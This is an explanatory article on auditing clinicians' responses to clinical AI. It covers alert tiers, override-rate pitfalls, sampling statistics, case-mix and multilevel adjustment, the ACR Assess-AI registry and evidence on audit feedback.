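Suppose an AI interrupts staff on a ward with 100 alerts a week, of which 13 are correct. Tired of false alarms, staff act on 60% of the correct ones, or about eight. The hospital then lets only the 20 highest-scoring alerts interrupt, eight of which are correct, and shows the rest as icons. Staff now act on 90% of the correct interruptive alerts and 30% of the correct icons. They act on about nine correct alerts instead of eight, with a fifth of the interruptions. But the five patients a week whose correct alerts appear only as icons are now half as likely to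 get a response.

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on real response rates, but trials of whole systems seldom measure the effect of the tiers. Penda's trials, for example, compared its traffic-light alerts with no visible alerts, not with alerts of a single kind. In *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026) reviewed 54 randomised trials and found mixed results for the 15 that tested predictive or decision-support tools. They conclude that success depended on how well the tool fitted into the workflow. That is plausible, but the better results may have come from better models, because no two of the trials tested the same system in the same clinical setting. A hospital could test the display separately by randomising wards to interruptive or tiered alerts from the same model.

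Clinicians who are forced to acknowledge an alert can click through it without considering it. Penda's compulsory red alerts made little difference at first, although some were also failing to appear. Requiring a written reason slows dismissal, but clinicians who must give one many times a day will learn the shortest entry the software accepts.

A usability test that lasts an afternoon will miss the habit of closing alerts unread, because that habit takes weeks to form. Designers therefore have to observe the same staff again after some months. They can also time how long each alert stays open. If staff close most alerts within a second, they have probably stopped reading them, and the hospital should remove or redesign those alerts before adding another click.

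## Auditing how clinicians respond

In an audit, a hospital systematically reviews records of how clinicians responded to AI, compares them with a standard, and gives staff the results. A hospital that times how long staff keep alerts open is already collecting some of this data. Auditing lets the hospital check whether a procedure or a redesigned alert is working with its own staff and patients.

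### What to record

Auditors need enough information to reconstruct what the clinician saw, thought and did, and whether she was right.

| What to record | What auditors can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| The exact output and the software version | Whether two clinicians responded to the same thing |
| Whether and when the clinician saw the output | Whether she overrode it or never saw it |
| Her judgement before seeing it | Whether the output changed her mind |
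| Her judgement after seeing it | Whether she agreed with it |
| What she did | Whether her judgement affected the patient's care |
| Her reason for any override | Whether she knew something the AI did not |
| The eventual diagnosis or outcome | Whether her response was right |

*Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a paper on AI for reading prostate biopsies, recommends a similar list and adds the condition of the equipment. A case in the Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) shows why equipment matters. After a breast-screening site upgraded the software on its mammography system, the AI flagged three times as many women as before, nearly half of the total. If radiologists had then overridden many more outputs, an auditor who didn't know about the upgrade might have concluded that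 the radiologists had stopped trusting the AI.

Hospitals also have to keep the records long enough to use them. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) simulated monitoring two commercial chest X-ray tools at two British hospital trusts. The monitoring platform kept raw data for only 30 days, and the researchers lost part of one trust's data because they extracted it too late. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the platform.

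Clicks are a poor measure of what clinicians thought of an AI result. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms that it developed. For four of them, radiologists can click to accept a result, send it for correction or reject it. These clicks undercount use, because a radiologist can read a result and use it without clicking. The number of times the software runs overcounts use, because nobody uses many of the results.

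One week, clicks on an algorithm that measures body composition rose far above the usual range. The team traced them to a new user who wanted the results of a kidney stone algorithm but had been clicking on both because of how the viewer listed them. From the click count alone, this person would have looked like an enthusiastic adopter. Mayo improved its training material in response.

Even a dedicated "agree" button can undercount how often radiologists agree with the AI. Balci's *How to Monitor AI in Radiology* reports on a March 2026 talk by Geraldine Dean, who leads clinical AI work at the imaging company Unilabs. Her team studied cases in which radiologists and the AI were known to have agreed, and found that the radiologists had pressed "agree" in only 70% of them. Balci's employer sells monitoring software, so it has an interest in showing that simple buttons are not enough.

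### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate, the share of outputs a clinician overrides, is easy to calculate but a poor measure of safety. Suppose clinicians C and D each see 500 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and each overrides 50. Both have an override rate of 10%, even if C overrode all 50 wrong outputs and D overrode only correct ones.

| | Clinician C | Clinician D |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
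| Wrong outputs overridden | 45 | 5 |
| Right outputs overridden (errors) | 5 | 45 |
| Wrong outputs followed (errors) | 5 | 45 |
| Total errors | 10 | 90 |

C and D have the same override rate, but D makes nine times as many errors. C is right 99% of the time when the AI is right (*a* in the opening section) and 90% of the time when the AI is wrong (*b*). For D, the figures are 90% and 10%. An audit that reported *a* and *b* separately would reveal this difference.

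The example assumes that overriding a right output always produces an error and that overriding a wrong one always leads to the right decision. That is true of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a bone is broken, but often not of treatment, because a doctor can reject a good plan for another good one, or reject a dangerous dose and choose a different dangerous dose. For treatment decisions, auditors have to rate what the doctor finally did.

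Agreement rates also don't show whether disagreements come from the AI's errors or the clinicians'. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* reports that radiologists in Moscow agreed with a mammography AI in 79.2% of 8,406 feedback responses. That figure could reflect an excellent AI used by overly sceptical radiologists or a mediocre one used by careful radiologists.

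The rate also depends on how many findings the AI includes in each output. In the study by Luis and colleagues, readers had to reject an output if they disagreed with any of its findings. If a reader agrees with 95% of individual findings and her disagreements are independent of each other, she would accept 86% of outputs with three findings but only 60% of those with ten.

### Chance and case mix

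Clinicians' measured override rates will differ by chance even if they all respond in the same way. If a clinician's long-run rate is *p*, about 95% of the rates that auditors would measure from *n* outputs lie within

p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p) / n).

If a clinician overrides 10% of outputs in the long run, the 95% limits for the observed override rate are 7.4% and 12.6% in a sample of 500 outputs, but 1.7% and 18.3% in a sample of 50. A clinician who overrides eight of 50 outputs may therefore have the same long-run rate as a colleague who overrides two.

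If a hospital compares 40 clinicians with the same true rate, about two will fall outside the limits by chance. Shrinking each estimate towards the group average, as the researchers did with the 140 radiologists, makes these false alarms less likely.

Estimates of *b* are even less reliable, because wrong outputs are uncommon. A clinician who sees 50 outputs from an AI that is right 90% of the time will see about five wrong ones. If she normally catches 80% of wrong outputs, she will catch three or fewer of the five about a quarter of the time. Collecting enough wrong outputs to judge one clinician could take years, and the software may well change in the meantime.

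A clinician's override rate can also depend on which patients they see. Suppose that staff as a whole override 5% of outputs for routine patients and 25% for complex ones. Clinician E sees 400 routine and 100 complex patients, so auditors would expect 45 overrides (0.05 × 400 + 0.25 × 100). Clinician F sees 100 routine and 400 complex patients, so auditors would expect 105. If E overrides 45 outputs and F overrides 100, F's raw rate is more than twice E's (20% versus 9%), but F has overridden slightly fewer outputs than expected for her patients.

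This kind of case-mix adjustment can use only what the record contains, so it can't account for a patient who told the doctor she wanted no more treatment if nobody wrote it down.

Adjustment can also hide a real problem. At Johns Hopkins, clinicians were more likely to dismiss sepsis alerts in the evening and at night. Adjusting for shift makes comparisons between day and night doctors fairer, but it also removes the difference the hospital most needs to fix. A sensible audit would adjust for shift when comparing doctors and report the gap between shifts separately.

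### Separating sites from clinicians

A clinician's override rate partly reflects where she works. A hospital with a low alert threshold sends its staff more false alarms, so even its most careful doctors will override more often. One way to separate the two influences is a multilevel model,

log(odds of an override) = m + s + c + k,

where *m* is the overall average, *s* is the site's departure from that average, *c* is the clinician's departure from colleagues at the same site, and *k* is the effect of the patient's characteristics. A large *s* is a reason to check the site's threshold, staffing and the accuracy of its alerts. A large *c* is a reason to talk to the clinician. If everyone at a site follows the same wrong outputs, *c* will be close to zero for all of them, and auditors who compare only colleagues will find nothing unusual.

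Luis and colleagues found that a trust's overall trend in agreement with the AI could differ from the trends of its individual readers. Four readers at each of two trusts assessed 180 X-rays each, in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the AI stayed steady at one trust. At the other it rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, according to the fitted model. One reader there agreed with the AI more over time and another agreed less, though either change could have been due to chance. A manager therefore couldn't conclude from the overall rise that all four readers were becoming more compliant.

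Luis and colleagues had no reference answers, so they couldn't tell whether the rise reflected over-reliance or readers correctly learning to trust a good system. The first trust's readers were mostly experienced radiographers with dedicated sessions, while the second trust's were senior trainees who fitted the work around clinical and on-call duties. With four readers per trust, the study cannot separate the effect of the site from that of the readers.

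### Errors hidden in agreement

When a clinician and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so disagreements are an obvious place to look for errors. The Royal College of Radiologists gives an example protocol for auditing an AI that detects pneumothorax, or air trapped around the lung. Staff compare the AI's results with radiologists' reports, and an expert ideally reviews the discrepancies. The protocol counts agreement as correct, so if the AI and the radiologist both miss a pneumothorax, the audit records a true negative.

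Suppose a hospital uses the AI on 10,000 X-rays. The radiologist and the AI disagree on 300, and the radiologist is wrong on 60 of these (20%). They agree on the other 9,700 and are both wrong on 97 (1%). An audit of disagreements alone would miss 97 of the 157 errors. The missed errors would include every case of over-reliance, since a radiologist who follows a wrong output agrees with it.

A hospital without time to review all 9,700 agreements can review a random sample. If auditors find three errors in 300 agreements, the estimate for all 9,700 is 97. If they find none, the true error rate could still be about 1%, because the upper 95% confidence limit after *n* cases without an error is roughly 3/*n*. Auditors should read the sampled images without the AI output or the original report, because seeing either might lead them to make the same mistake.

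Auditors can find more errors for the same effort by also reviewing suspicious-looking agreements between clinicians and the AI, such as those for patients who soon returned with the same complaint. A second AI could help select them. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* proposes using a group of other models to check software that detects bleeding in the brain. Different models can make the same mistakes, though, so auditors still need the random sample.

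The Royal College of Radiologists gives the example of a rise in disagreement from 3% to 8% over two audits, which could prompt a targeted review. A fall may also deserve review, because radiologists who reject fewer results over time, as they did with the AI for blood clots in the lungs, may be learning or growing complacent.

The college also describes running an AI in "shadow mode" before launch, with its results hidden from clinicians. Auditors can then compare clinicians' later readings with earlier ones that the AI could not have influenced.

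### Registries and monitoring programmes

The American College of Radiology (ACR) launched a national registry called Assess-AI in November 2024. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, sites submit their AI results, details of the scans and patients, and the text of radiologists' reports. A language model extracts the findings from each report, and the registry calculates how often they match the AI's results. Each site can compare its figures with national benchmarks and with similar facilities, and its staff can investigate the mismatches. A site with far more mismatches than similar sites has good reason to check its scanners and software.

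The registry is less useful for auditing how radiologists respond, because they may have seen the AI output before writing their reports. If an AI is right 90% of the time and radiologists copy every output, their reports will match the AI every time, including the 10% of cases it gets wrong. ACR calls the extracted findings "surrogate ground truth" and acknowledges that language models make mistakes, but even perfect extraction would not solve this problem.

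Only four health systems were fully live on the registry, with dozens more preparing to join, when Radiology Business published *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*.

Other monitoring is also at an early stage. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 American and European radiologists in 2024. Most of the radiologists' AI projects had not reached full clinical use. The most common monitoring method was to go back and compare AI results with reports by hand. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools had a plan for post-deployment surveillance.

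### What feedback achieves

An audit protects patients only if someone acts on the results. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, a 2025 review of 292 randomised trials, found that feedback increased the share of care meeting the desired standard by an average of 6.2 percentage points (confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). The median improvement was only 2.7 points, and about a quarter of the measured outcomes did not improve.

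Feedback seemed to work better when it covered the individual clinician's practice, compared it with that of top performers, came from a respected colleague and included a specific plan. Contrary to the reviewers' expectations, repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects. Effects were larger where performance was initially poor, but this doesn't show that the weakest clinicians within a hospital improved most.

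Most of this evidence comes from outside AI. The trials date from 2020 or earlier, and most tried to change prescribing or test-ordering, where the goal is often agreed, such as fewer unnecessary antibiotics. By contrast, a clinician who learns that she overrides the AI more often than her colleagues can't tell whether she should override it less. She would learn more from seeing the wrong outputs she followed and the right ones she rejected.

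Penda Health came close to giving clinicians feedback on their AI use when it told them their rates of unresolved red alerts, but it introduced faster software at nearly the same time. A trial could isolate the effect of feedback by giving every clinician the same AI and randomly choosing who receives feedback. Like a trial of training, it would need to measure *a* and *b* separately.

### Objections to auditing clinicians

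Staff may see an audit as surveillance, with some reason. The report data format in ACR's *Assess-AI Ingest Specification* (2024) includes information about the reporting physician, although the comparisons ACR describes are between facilities. Managers could use a hospital's own records to discipline staff, and lawyers could use them in court. Clinicians who fear this may enter the reason that looks best instead of the real one.

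Removing names would ease that fear, but it would also prevent individual feedback, which Cochrane found more effective than feedback to teams. A hospital could instead give each clinician her results privately, through a colleague she trusts, and show managers only the figures for the whole site. It would have to state in advance which findings, such as repeated serious errors, it would share beyond the clinician and that colleague.

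An audit can also pressure staff to comply with the AI. If managers treat a high override rate as a fault, the easiest way to satisfy them is to accept every AI output. If clinicians C and D both did that, each would make 50 errors, up from 10 for C and down from 90 for D. The variation between them would disappear, but their total would still be 100 errors.

Missing reference answers are a harder problem because they are not missing at random. A doctor who dismisses an alert may order no test, so nobody learns whether the alert was right. Suppose 100 patients have a positive AI result and 40 of them have the disease. A doctor tests 50 and finds 20 cases, leaving 20 undiagnosed among the patients she didn't test. An auditor who assumes that untested patients are healthy will score all 50 overrides as correct, although 20 were wrong. Following up a random sample of the untested patients would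 reveal this error. If no test can settle the question, a panel of experts can judge the records. Its members will sometimes disagree, and those cases are better suited to discussion than to scoring.

Auditing costs burden small sites most. Assess-AI's listed fees range from $1,500 for the smallest practices to $12,500 for the largest, plus a one-time $500 registration fee for organisations new to ACR's registries. Staff also need time to investigate mismatches. Language models may save some labour. Balci reports that Dean's team used one to extract findings from 100,000 cases in three days, while human reviewers had not finished by day 64.

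For hospitals without such software, the Royal College of Radiologists suggests a simple manual audit in which staff review every X-ray the AI flagged over a set period. This is cheap, but it can't detect what the AI missed unless staff also review some unflagged X-rays.

The radiologists Chow and colleagues interviewed suggested that regional networks could support small hospitals. If ten hospitals each reviewed 30 randomly chosen agreements and found no errors, the combined 300 cases would suggest that shared errors affected no more than about 1% of agreements across the network. But each hospital's own 30 cases would be compatible with a rate of up to about 10%, so one hospital could still have a serious problem.
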